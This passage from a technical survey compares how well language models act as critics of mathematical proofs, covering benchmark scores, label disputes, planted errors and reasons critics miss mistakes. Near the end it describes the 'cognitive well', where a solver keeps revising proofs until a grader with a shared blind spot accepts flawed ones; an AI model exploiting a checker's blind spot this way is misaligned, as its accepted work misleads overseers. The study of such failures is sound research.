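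| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9% | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8% | 85.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 83.0% | 63.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-4B without that training | 74.3% | 37.1% | 53.8% |

Few of these numbers can be compared directly with earlier ones. The Hard2Verify column covers whole solutions, so the comparable figure is GPT-5's balanced accuracy on that task, 89.7%, not its 69.7% for locating the first error. On this measure, GPT-5, a 2025 model, appears to beat all four newer models. With only 200 solutions, the sampling error on a score near 85% is at least 2.5 points, which could explain part of the gap.

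Differences in prompts and scoring could account for the rest. For Qwen3-8B on the same task and measure, Pandit and colleagues report 77.6%, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report 52.4% for what appears to be the same model before training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mark an answer wrong if their program can't read it, which may also explain why Qwen3-4B scored 37.1%, below chance, on a yes-or-no question.

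On ProcessBench, the 2026 models labelled every step, while the 2024 critics gave one step number. On IMO-GradingBench, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues replaced the four labels with two, fully correct or not, and dropped 13 proofs that were too long. They queried the Claude models directly but ran GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's coding tool, which adds its own instructions to the prompt. This difference may partly explain the 5-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the others on ProcessBench.

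### How high a score can go

The PRM800K-trained model in the table scores 83.0% on ProcessBench, level with commercial models that are presumably many times its size. On the other two tests it is 18 to 28 points behind them. It accepts about 79% of the IMO-GradingBench proofs, although only 30% are fully correct. So its ProcessBench score doesn't mean that it checks proofs as well as Claude Fable 5.1. ProcessBench probably no longer separates good critics from very good ones. o1-mini's score of 87.9% in 2024, under a different prompt, also suggests this.

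The small model does well partly because its training data, PRM800K, resembles ProcessBench. PRM800K's problems come from MATH, one of ProcessBench's four sources, and the solutions in both are short.

Marking conventions may also affect scores. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a critic to flag the first step that is not justified, which is stricter than the ProcessBench rule. Their training raised Qwen3-4B's Hard2Verify score from 37.1% to 72.8% but left its ProcessBench score almost unchanged, at 74.9%. During a longer training run, the number of ProcessBench solutions in which the critic flagged a step before the one the experts marked rose from 158 to 379. This would be expected if the critic had learned a stricter standard, but the training data also changed during the run, and the team did not examine the early flags.

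The experts themselves also disagree. The agreement figures in Zheng and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how an individual expert would score. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions in the test, the first three annotators agreed on the step in 47.8% of cases, three out of four in 25.6%, and three out of five in 26.6%. A randomly chosen annotator therefore matched the final label in

0.478 × 1 + 0.256 × 3/4 + 0.266 × 3/5 ≈ 83%

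of these cases. The same calculation gives 94% for correct solutions, so the annotator's F1 would be about 88% on Omni-MATH and 91% on average over the four sets. These figures are too generous, because each annotator's vote helped to decide the label and the team had discarded the solutions on which the experts could not agree. A critic could still do better than a typical annotator by matching the majority more often. But once critics score in the mid-80s, a good share of their remaining "mistakes" may be cases where experts would also disagree, and only a fresh look at those cases could show how many.

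IMO-GradingBench has a similar problem. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts grade 48 olympiad solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. The paper cites an agreement rate of about 90% for competition proofs judged only as right or wrong.

The two-label version of IMO-GradingBench puts its boundary between 6 and 7 points, where graders may disagree about whether a flaw is a minor error or an acceptable omission. A critic that accepted every "almost correct" proof but otherwise agreed with the experts would be right on all of the correct proofs and about two thirds of the rest, for a balanced accuracy of about 83%. The commercial models score between 81% and 85%, though their mistakes may be quite different from this critic's. A breakdown by grade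 would show whether they are poor at finding errors or only more lenient than the graders.

### Which step is the first error

Experts who agree on what went wrong in a solution can still disagree about which step to mark as the error. Suppose a solver wants the probability that two balls drawn together from a bag of three red and two blue balls are both red. In step 1, the solver counts 3 × 2 = 6 ways to draw two red balls. In step 2, the solver counts 10 ways to draw any two balls and gives the answer as 6/10. The correct answer is 3/10. The count in step 1 is right if the order of the balls matters, and the count in step 2 is right if it doesn't. The mistake is combining the two counts, so an annotator could reasonably mark either step.

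Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found many human-marked solutions in which the error could fairly be placed at more than one step. In one, the solution misidentifies a pattern of remainders in step 3 and applies it in step 4, and they consider either step a fair choice. They therefore accept a critic's answer if it is within one step of the human label. This rule is generous for short solutions. With five steps, a random guess falls within one step of a random label 52% of the time, compared with 20% for an exact match.

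Along with this tolerance, they added a stricter rule that the critic must also correct the solution and reach a valid result, because they had seen critics pick the right step while misunderstanding the error. With both rules, o1-mini averages 65% on the four ProcessBench sets, far below the 87.9% that Zheng and colleagues reported. On Omni-MATH it falls from 82.4% to 38.6%. The tolerance can only raise a score, so most of the fall probably comes from requiring a correction. This requirement tests solving as well as checking, since a critic may see why a step fails but be unable to finish an olympiad problem.

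### Solving skill and checking skill

In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested whether critics find errors easily when given a correct solution to compare with, as they should if they miss errors mainly because they cannot solve the problem. The models had to find the first error in each of 1,002 flawed student attempts at grade-school problems and 2,077 flawed solutions from PRM800K.

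With a reference solution, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 63.6% on the grade-school problems and from 39.3% to 43.7% on PRM800K, but it was still often wrong. The reference often used a different method from the student's, so the steps of the two solutions didn't match. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first use the reference to correct the student's solution while keeping the student's method. Given this corrected version alongside the original, GPT-4o reached 49.4% on PRM800K, and Llama 3.1 405B reached 47.9%, double its accuracy without any help. All six models are 2024 chat models that do not reason at length, so the sweeping claim in the paper's title doesn't extend to the critics of 2026.

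One of the six, Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which was tuned for solving mathematics, did worse with the corrected version than with no help. On the grade-school problems, its accuracy fell from 45.0% to 19.1%, about the level of random guessing. It often left the student's error in place and changed later lines until they reached the known answer, even on problems it could solve on its own.

Across all six models, whether a model could solve a problem correlated only weakly (below 0.2) with whether it found the error in a student's solution. The weak correlation is less surprising for the grade-school problems, because most of the models solved nearly all of them. If a model solves 95% of the problems and locates 60% of the errors, the correlation cannot exceed 0.28, even if it misses the error in every problem it can't solve. PRM800K's harder problems are a fairer test, and the correlation was weak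 there too.

Other results also indicate that training a model to solve problems does not by itself make it a better critic. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored 45.5%, while the general model of the same size, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 61.2%. In a more controlled comparison, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to solve problems. The share it solved rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its ProcessBench score fell from 74.3% to 71.2%, and it did slightly worse on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench.

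Across models, however, solving and critiquing ability tend to go together. On Hard2Verify, critics rank roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic needs some minimum solving ability. These findings are compatible because larger and better-trained models are better at both tasks, while extra practice at solving can improve solving without improving critiquing.

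Pandit and colleagues also argue that checking is easier than solving, because each of the three models labelled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But if a critic accepts every step, the share it labels correctly equals the share written correctly. The result therefore shows only that the models do better than accepting everything, not that a critic can be much weaker than the model it checks. Claude Sonnet 4 caught few errors in the solutions of the two stronger models, which is evidence against that possibility.

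### From competition problems to other proofs

High scores on these tests show that a prompted model can find many of the mistakes other models make, as judged by people who did not rely on a model's opinion. The scores don't predict a critic's error rate in future use, partly because that rate depends on which model wrote the solutions. If stronger models make subtler mistakes, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini suggest, a critic's score on solutions from 2025 will overstate how well it checks solutions from 2026. Newer critics may also have seen the problems and official solutions during training, since all three tests are public. Luong and colleagues altered or newly wrote most of their problems to prevent memorization, but this works only for models trained before the test came out.

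The reliability of a critic's approval, like its precision, depends on what share of the proofs are flawed. A critic that judged 85% of correct proofs and 85% of flawed ones correctly would be close to the best result on IMO-GradingBench, where 30% of the proofs are correct. With that share, 71% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. If a model were attempting problems almost too hard for it and only 5% of its proofs were correct, the figure would drop to 23%.

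Competition problems are also tidier than research problems. The statement to prove is known to be true, an official solution exists, and the solutions in Hard2Verify average about nine steps. A research proof may run to dozens of pages and cite results that nobody has checked recently, and the statement it is meant to prove may be false.

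## Tests with planted or machine-checked errors

Marking solutions by hand is slow, and experts do not always agree on where the first error is. Researchers can avoid part of this work by planting an error at a chosen place in a correct solution and asking a critique model to find it. They can also use a logical language simple enough for a program to check every step and report the first one that fails.

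Planting gives researchers control over the error. They could take a correct solution to the cosine problem and write three flawed versions. The first could claim that 568 − 360 = 218, the second could use the false identity, and the third could omit the reason why 152 is the only solution. The problem and most of the wording stay the same, so if a critic catches the first error and misses the third, the type of error is the likely reason. Sun and colleagues used this kind of control when they planted flaws that left the final answer unchanged. In Hard2Verify, by contrast, the errors are those that three models happened to make, and the subtlest ones may also be in the hardest problems.

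Planting errors can also provide labels for mistakes that readers would overlook. Experts who mark natural solutions record only the errors they find, so a flawed step is labeled correct if they all miss the flaw.

### Errors planted to cost a set number of points

The hand-made part of Trojan-Bench consists of the 48 olympiad solutions that Ospanov and colleagues gave to two experts. The team started from reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each new solution, they drew a target grade at random and introduced errors into the parts of the proof worth the points to be deducted. In Problem 1, for example, the solver must show that the digits of nᵏ in base 2n all exceed a given number once the odd number n is large enough. An error in a foundation of that proof, such as the use of base 2n, loses more than one point because later parts depend on it.

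The team lists 71 planted errors: 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications.

Critics must grade each solution from 0 to 7, and the score is the quadratic weighted kappa between their grades and the experts'. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and it penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. Formally,

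κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49,

where Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives i and the other j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. Confusing a 7 with a 3 therefore costs 16 times as much as confusing it with a 6.

The two experts agree at 0.76. Even with the reference solution and the marking scheme, the models stay below 0.70, a level some guidelines for automated scoring in education treat as acceptable. Without these, the models reach at most 0.53. The table gives average scores for single attempts.

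| Model | Kappa with reference and scheme | Kappa without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, better of two modes | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The reference solution helps most of these models but makes Qwen3.5-27B much worse. Ospanov and colleagues found that it also hurt some smaller models, which often failed to follow the reference and invented content instead.

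The reference also changes the direction of the grading mistakes. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored solutions more than a point too high with the reference and about half a point too low without it. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also graded more generously with the reference. This may be because a planted solution, unlike one written independently, is mostly a copy of the reference, so a model that compares the two will find that they largely match.

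Some of the shortfall arises because models choose the wrong grade, not because they miss the error. The team also tried MABGrader, in which a model writes a defence of every grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates these defences, spending more attempts on the promising ones. This raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score from 0.45 (for a majority vote of 16 attempts) to 0.63, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score hardly changed, at 0.66. Like IMO-GradingBench, the test does not check whether a critic finds the faulty step.

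The gap between the best models and the experts is also uncertain. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, its sampling error with 48 solutions is about 0.06 at a kappa of 0.76 and 0.08 at 0.66, so the gap could be due to chance. The experts also often gave the same solution different grades, even though the team designed each error to lose a definite number of points. People can therefore disagree about how serious a planted error is even when its location is known.

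### Letting a language model plant the errors

Planting errors by hand is feasible for 48 solutions but would take too long for thousands, so Ospanov and colleagues built TROJAN, a pipeline in which Claude Opus 4.6 plants them. The model receives a problem, its reference solution, the marking scheme, one human example and a target score for each item in the scheme. It may paraphrase the reference closely for items where the target is full marks, and must introduce a suitable error for the rest. The same model then criticizes the solution under a separate prompt and revises it. This repeats until the critic has accepted the solution twice in a row, or for at most five rounds.

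The pipeline produced 200 solutions to problems from four competitions. Two experts graded 50 of them, and 83% of their grades were within one point of the target grades, with a kappa of 0.78. The team excluded Claude Opus 4.6 from the evaluation because models tend to favour their own output, but included Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same model family.

PRMBench (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a test for process reward models, also uses a language model to edit errors into correct solutions. It tests judgments of individual steps rather than grades. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran four commercial models from 2026 on its 6,216 items and measured how often each found the first error. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 48.6%, Claude Opus 5 scored 47.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.1%.

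PRMBench normally uses PRMScore, which treats only the erroneous steps as incorrect. The critics in this comparison were instructed to mark every step after the first error as incorrect too, so PRMScore would have penalized them for following this instruction, which first-error accuracy avoids.

These scores are surprisingly low. With the same prompt layout, the three Claude models had an F1 of about 85% on ProcessBench, so they must have located at least 73% of the errors there. Planted errors may be harder to find, but Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, scored 42.5% on PRMBench without training as a critic, and 47.4% after training on labels from a formal proof checker. On the proofs in IMO-GradingBench, the trained version was still at least 14 points behind the commercial models.

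When models of such different strength score nearly the same, a problem with the test is a more likely cause than a shared lack of skill. Some edits may be labeled as errors even though a critic could reasonably accept them, or the labeled step may differ from the one a critic would pick. Checking a sample of the items that all the models miss would show which. Until then, a PRMBench score of 48% is poor evidence that frontier models overlook half of all errors.

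### Logic that a program can check

A program can find the errors in a proof without human annotators if the logic is simple enough. For example, a proof might establish "if A then B" and "B", then conclude "A". The program can check this step by trying all four combinations of true and false for A and B. When A is false and B is true, both premises hold but the conclusion fails, so the step is invalid. A step with three variables has eight combinations to check.

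Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of checking in *LogicGraph* to test language models as judges. They generated 900 logic puzzles by working backwards from a conclusion to premises, then had a language model turn the formulas into short stories about hospitals, research teams and similar subjects. Other models wrote the proofs, so the errors were the models' own, although the puzzles were artificial.

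Wu and colleagues checked the proofs in two ways. In one, a language model read the proof alongside a reference and judged it directly. In the other, a language model only translated each step into formal notation, and Prover9, an automated theorem prover, checked whether the step followed from its cited premises. The table shows how often each method agreed with human annotators.

| Method | Single steps | Whole proofs |
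| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning, as judge | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, Prover9 as judge | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The first and last rows use the same model. It disagreed with the annotators on nearly a quarter of the steps when it had to judge them, but on only about one step in eighty when it just had to translate them. So it usually understood what the steps claimed but went wrong in deciding whether they followed. The annotators were four of the paper's authors, so their agreement with its method is a little less independent than would be ideal.

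Wu and colleagues give examples of judges rejecting valid steps and accepting invalid ones. In one proof, a step concluded that C is false from three facts: A or B holds, A rules out C, and B rules out C. The step is valid because C is ruled out in either case, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected it when acting as judge. Wu and colleagues think judges have trouble when a step compresses several logical operations into one line.

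In another proof, a step concluded that a condition was controlled because a system was operational and had dispensers. A rule in the puzzle allowed this inference, but the step did not cite it. Prover9 rejected the step, but the language models accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule.

Whether the second case is a serious mistake depends on the marking convention. The conclusion was true, and the rule was stated. A human marker who flags a missing justification only when it affects a solution's validity, as in ProcessBench, might well accept the step. But a critic that fills in missing premises would also accept an invalid proof if the premise it supplied were false. The paper presents these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common each kind of mistake is.

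### Slips and real errors

Strict checking by program creates its own problem by flagging trivial faults. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write, check and complete proofs. Most of the proofs are in NDL, a formal language small enough to explain in a prompt. The problems have no subject matter, so a model can't accept a proof just because it recognizes the theorem.

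In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned a sound argument but misread how NDL groups a chain of "and"s. In NDL, "p and q and r" means "p and (q and r)", but Gemini treated it as "(p and q) and r". A strict checker stopped at this error, though a mathematician would hardly notice the difference.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a second checker, which repairs faults of this kind and continues to the first substantive error. It corrects missing brackets and treats "A and B" and "B and A" as the same, but it still rejects a conclusion that does not follow. On the easiest proof-writing task, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of correct proofs from 60% to 94%. The typical gain across 24 models was 19 points.

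Even a machine-checked label depends on a convention. A strict checker and a tolerant one can mark different steps as the first error in the same proof. A critic trained on strict labels would learn to flag bracketing as an error, and a critic tested on them would be expected to do so. Machine checking does make the labels consistent, because it applies the chosen convention in the same way to every proof.

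On ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou also report that models often write a faulty inference in a proof and then reject the same inference when shown it alone. Even the best models do this. In such cases the model can recognize the error but does not do so while writing the whole proof. A critic that reads a long proof in one pass might similarly miss errors it could recognize in isolation, but this result covers only proofs the models were writing.

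### A model's own mistakes, located by a program

A third design uses a program to locate errors that a model makes unprompted. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked Claude models to prove theorems, writing each step both in English and in Lean, the language of a proof assistant. The researchers withheld Lean's output so that the models would not repair their mistakes. They marked the first step that failed in Lean as the first error in the English proof, after a second model had discarded failures that seemed to concern only the formal code.

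The LeanPRM-Bench test has 100 correct proofs and 100 flawed ones. A critic succeeds on a proof only if it labels every step correctly. Claude Opus 5 did so for 80.3% of the proofs, Claude Fable 5.1 for 78.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol for 75.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 for 71.7%.

In one set of runs, all four models disagreed with the reference labels on the same 26 proofs. Some of those labels are probably wrong. Claude Opus 5 reviewed steps from the same pipeline without seeing their labels, and judged 13 out of 30 sound in each of the two largest classes of supposed mathematical error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues agree that most of the steps it judged sound were correct and that their Lean versions had failed for a formal reason. If all 26 labels were wrong, a critic that reads the mathematics correctly could score at most 87%.

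### Whether planted errors are too artificial

One objection to planted errors is that they do not resemble the mistakes models actually make. An edit can leave traces. For example, if a solution claims that 568 − 360 = 218 and then continues with 208, a reader can spot the mismatch without doing the subtraction. The people or models that plant the errors also choose which ones to include. Ospanov and colleagues used logical gaps most often, partly because these were easier to control and spot, but they may not be typical of the errors a critic will face.

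Natural errors also have a purpose that planted ones may lack. Wu and colleagues found that models without a valid route to the conclusion tend to invent an intermediate claim that gets them there. Because the model invents the claim to fill a gap, it fits the surrounding argument. An error planted in a finished proof may not fit as well.

The usual argument for planting errors is that natural errors can't be controlled. Natural errors change with every new generation of models, so a critic's score may fall because the errors became subtler or because the proofs became longer, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the score alone. For the same reason, researchers often plant errors in scientific papers to measure how well critics read them.

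Trojan-Bench offers some evidence on this dispute. Ospanov and colleagues compared the 48 hand-made solutions with 48 made by their pipeline for the same competition, and the models' results on the two sets correlated at 0.89. The hand-made errors were somewhat harder, with kappa lower by 0.07 on average. This supports using a language model instead of a person to plant errors, but because both sets consist of deliberately damaged proofs, it does not show that planted errors behave like natural ones.

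Two tests can also correlate highly across a wide range of models but disagree about the best ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the strongest graders on the hand-made set, did much worse on the synthetic one. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested nine models on both PRMBench, which uses planted errors, and Hard2Verify, which uses natural ones. The two sets of scores correlate at about 0.94 across all nine models, but at only about 0.1 among the four commercial ones. This comparison is rough, because four models are too few to measure a correlation well and the Hard2Verify scores concern whole solutions rather than first errors. Still, this evidence suggests that planted errors can separate weak critics from strong ones, but that a choice between two strong critics should be based on natural errors.

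## The logical errors that critics miss

A score shows how often a critic misses errors, but not which errors it misses or why. To find out, researchers read the missed errors one at a time. They usually read only a few dozen and rely on their own judgment, so these studies show what goes wrong more reliably than how often it happens.

### A lemma that becomes stronger when used

Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO concerns functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers. For every x and y, at least one of these equations must hold:

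f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The solver must find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for a single function f as r varies. The answer is 2.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written solution that first shows that a set S of numbers cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That does not follow, because the set {1, −2} doesn't contain both d and −d for any d, yet it has one positive and one negative element.

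The stronger claim is true when S is the set of values of f(r) + f(−r), which makes the error harder to notice. Every function of this kind has f(0) = 0, so S always contains 0. Since S has at most two elements, at most one is nonzero, so S can't contain both positive and negative elements. A critic that looks for a counterexample among functions of this kind will therefore find none. But the solution can't use this argument, because it still has to prove that S has at most two elements.

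Barkallah and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the solution as separate lemmas, each with its own premises and proof, and check them one by one. When the exact wording of the earlier result appeared next to the argument that used it, the model detected the change and rejected the later lemma. They present the case as an error that was caught, so it shows how such an error arises but not that ordinary critics miss it.

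### Missing cases and unsupported claims

Pandit and colleagues describe two errors that the open model Seed-OSS-36B missed as a critic, both in solutions to problems shortlisted for the IMO. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomial expressions were equal for a single input and concluded that their coefficients matched. The annotators objected that the equality held "only at one point". For example, x² and x are equal at x = 1 but are different polynomials.

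The other problem asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to rule out every other α by writing it as m + β, with m an integer and β its fractional part. It considered odd m with β of at least 2/3, but the annotators pointed out that it ignored even m with β below 1/3. One such number is α = 2.1, which fails the condition because the sum for n = 10 is 111. The omission left the proof incomplete but didn't affect the final answer.

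The table gives invented examples of five other kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Flawed argument | Why it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unjustified "without loss of generality" | To prove a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ ab² + bc² + ca² for positive numbers, assume a ≥ b ≥ c. The left side minus the right side is (a − b)(b − c)(a − c), which is then at least 0. | At a = 1, b = 2, c = 3, the left side is 23 and the right side is 25. Swapping two letters changes the inequality, so the solver may not choose their order freely. |
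| Converse used for an implication | Every odd prime n divides 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. This n divides 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1, so n is prime. | 341 = 11 × 31 is not prime, but it divides 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1023 and therefore 2³⁴⁰ − 1. |
| Theorem applied without its hypotheses | If xy = 1, then x + y ≥ 2, because an arithmetic mean is at least the geometric mean. | The theorem requires nonnegative numbers. At x = y = −1, the sum is −2. |
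| Bound that fails at the edge | 2ⁿ > n² for every integer n ≥ 4. | At n = 4, both sides are 16. |
| Circular step | By L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces two functions by their derivatives, sin x / x tends to cos 0 / 1 = 1 as x tends to 0. | The derivative of sin x at 0 is, by definition, the limit of sin x / x, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. |

Some of these errors are much easier to find by testing values than others. A critic can refute the claim about 2ⁿ by trying n = 4, but the smallest counterexample to the claim about primes is 341. No test of values can expose the circular argument, because its conclusion is true. To find that error, the critic has to trace what each step depends on.

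### Omitted steps in accepted solutions

An audit of one critic found that every incorrect solution it was known to have accepted was wrong because of an omission. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare the style of correct solutions to competition problems, so they needed an inexpensive way to discard incorrect ones. They had the open model gpt-oss-120B check each final answer, then check whether every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact.

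To test this filter, they compared its verdicts on 200 random solutions with those of GPT-5.4, a stronger model, and read the 17 solutions on which the two disagreed. The filter was right about 4, wrongly rejected 3, and wrongly accepted 10. Each of those 10 solutions omitted an important step in the reasoning, and most used an approach that could plausibly have led to a correct proof if completed.

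Omissions probably dominate partly because the filter had already removed solutions with a wrong answer, which also removed many false calculations. Petrov and colleagues read only the cases where the two models disagreed, so the audit can't reveal errors that both models missed. Their estimate that the filter is 93.5% accurate assumes that the two models were right whenever they agreed.

### Twenty-six proofs that four models mislabel

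Four commercial models all disagreed with the reference labels on 26 LeanPRM-Bench proofs. Some of those labels are doubtful, so the disagreements may not all be mistakes by the models.

In at least two of the 26 proofs, the commercial models raised false alarms rather than missing errors, because the reference labels mark every step correct. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tested a small verifier trained largely on labels from their own pipeline, and it matched the reference labels on 8 of the 26 proofs, including these two. Apart from the examples they print, they attribute the disagreements to the checker's conventions, such as marking the last step wrong when a proof stops too early.

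One printed example shows how much it matters whether the last step of an unfinished proof counts as an error. The proof has to find two distinct zeros of a sum of quadratic functions, but it derives an inequality, defines S as the sum of some coefficients in step 19, and stops. The reference labels mark step 19 as incorrect, while all four commercial models accepted every step. Defining S is not an error, and the prompt did not tell the models to mark unfinished proofs this way. Still, a critic that accepted the whole proof would have missed that it never reaches its conclusion.

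The other example concerns 1,985 different positive integers whose prime factors are all less than 26. The proof must show that the product of some four of them is a fourth power. There are nine primes below 26, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of even and odd exponents. The product of two numbers with the same pattern is a square. The claim in Step 5 is that removing such pairs one at a time from n numbers yields at least (n − 512)/2 pairs.

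The reference label marks step 5 as unjustified, but the argument works. While more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a pattern, so the solver can keep removing pairs until at most 512 numbers are left.

Step 6 has a gap. It identifies each pair by the square root of its product and assumes that these roots are all different, but the pairs (1, 16) and (2, 8) both have the product 16 and so the same root, 4. The proof doesn't mention this case, though it is easy to handle because two separate pairs with the same root already give four numbers whose product is a fourth power (here 4⁴ = 256). Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, possibly because of this gap. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof and so missed the gap. The example counts as a shared miss, but the two models that objected at step 6 were arguably more accurate than the label.

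All four models therefore missed a real error in at least one and at most 23 of the 26 proofs. The lower limit counts only the unfinished proof about quadratics, and the upper limit leaves out the two false alarms and the proof about 1,985 integers. In its audit of the two largest classes of error, Claude Opus 5 judged 43% of the flagged steps sound. If that rate held for all 100 flawed proofs in the test, about 43 would have doubtful labels, more than enough to explain the other 22 cases. But Claude Opus 5 is one of the four models, so its audit would also miss any error it tends to overlook. Mathematicians would have to read the 26 proofs to settle the number.

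The four commercial models catch errors that the small verifier misses. The verifier mislabelled 12 of the 128 proofs that all four models labelled correctly. One of the 12 is an inequality proof that relies on a false algebraic identity, which a reader can refute by substituting numbers. All four models flagged the identity, but the verifier accepted it.

### Why critics miss errors

The best-supported explanation is that critics fill gaps themselves. A critic that can complete an argument may treat it as complete, which would explain why gpt-oss-120B accepted so many promising but unfinished solutions. Two other results fit this explanation. Language models overlooked an uncited rule in the study by Wu and colleagues, and they accepted flawed solutions with right answers in the study by Sun and colleagues.

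Barkallah and colleagues provide some experimental support. GPT-5.4 mini found errors more accurately when it read a solution rewritten so that every lemma stated its premises than when it read the original, though it read the whole text at once in both cases. The rewritten version left less for the critic to fill in. But a critic that can fill a gap doesn't have to accept it. GPT-5.4 could presumably complete more of the ten unfinished solutions than gpt-oss-120B could, and it rejected them all.

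Fluent writing may also make errors harder to notice, but the evidence is weaker. Petrov and colleagues tested OPC-R1-8B, a small model trained to judge proofs, on their 200 solutions. It judged 71.5% of them correctly, a lower accuracy than its developers had reported on their own data. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the problems were harder and that stronger models write more convincing incorrect solutions, but they did not test these explanations separately. They also observe that models often write elegant-looking but wrong proofs when they can't solve a problem. To show that polish itself misleads critics, researchers would need to give them the same flawed argument in polished and in clumsy prose.

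Length is another possible cause. In the IMO problem, the critic had to remember the exact wording of a result while reading a later lemma. Barkallah and colleagues prove that checking a proof in separate parts limits how much text a model must read at once. If the premises, conclusion and proof of each part have length at most L, and the parts are nested at most D levels deep, each check needs a context of at most

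c · L(L + D + 1),

where c does not depend on the number of parts. A model that reads the whole proof at once needs a context that grows with the proof. The theorem doesn't show that models check short texts more reliably. For that, Barkallah and colleagues rely on earlier findings that performance drops as the input gets longer, an effect known as context rot.

Their own results only partly support this. On the short solutions in Hard2Verify, whole-proof reading and separate checks each found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs. On research papers, which are much longer, separate checks found more of the known errors than whole-paper reading did. That difference fits the length explanation, although research papers are also harder in other ways.

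Asking GPT-5.4 mini about one step at a time did not help when the prompt still included the whole solution. The model needed six runs this way, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as it found in a single ordinary reading. It did even worse when the prompt included only the problem and the step being judged. A short context therefore seems to help only if it contains the premises the step depends on.

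#### Shared blind spots and the "cognitive well"

Critics may also share blind spots with each other and with the models that write the proofs. If the four commercial models made independent mistakes on LeanPRM-Bench at their reported rates, all four would mislabel the same proof less than once in 200 proofs on average. They did so 26 times. But wrong labels and unusually difficult proofs would also produce such overlap. A shared blind spot is plausible because three of the four critics are Claude models, and Claude models also wrote the proofs. Confirming it would require a test with more independent critics. The results of Pandit and colleagues are similarly ambiguous, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the most trouble with errors in Gemini's solutions.

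A shared blind spot does more damage when a solver keeps revising its work until a critic accepts it. Barkallah and colleagues report that *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) identified a failure of this kind, the "cognitive well", in which a grader keeps missing the same basic mistake across a family of candidate proofs.

Suppose a solver writes 100 proofs, of which 10 are correct, 60 contain errors that the grader catches, and 30 contain the same error, which the grader misses. The grader accepts 40 proofs, and 30 of them are wrong. If the solver keeps rewriting the rejected proofs, with the same proportion of each outcome, until the grader accepts them all, the errors that the grader catches disappear. The number of correct proofs rises from 10 to 25, and the number with the missed error rises from 30 to 75.

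Running the same grader again doesn't help if it misses the error every time. To catch such errors, Dang and colleagues extracted uncertain lemmas and checked each in a fresh context, without the proof that relied on it.

### Objections to sound steps

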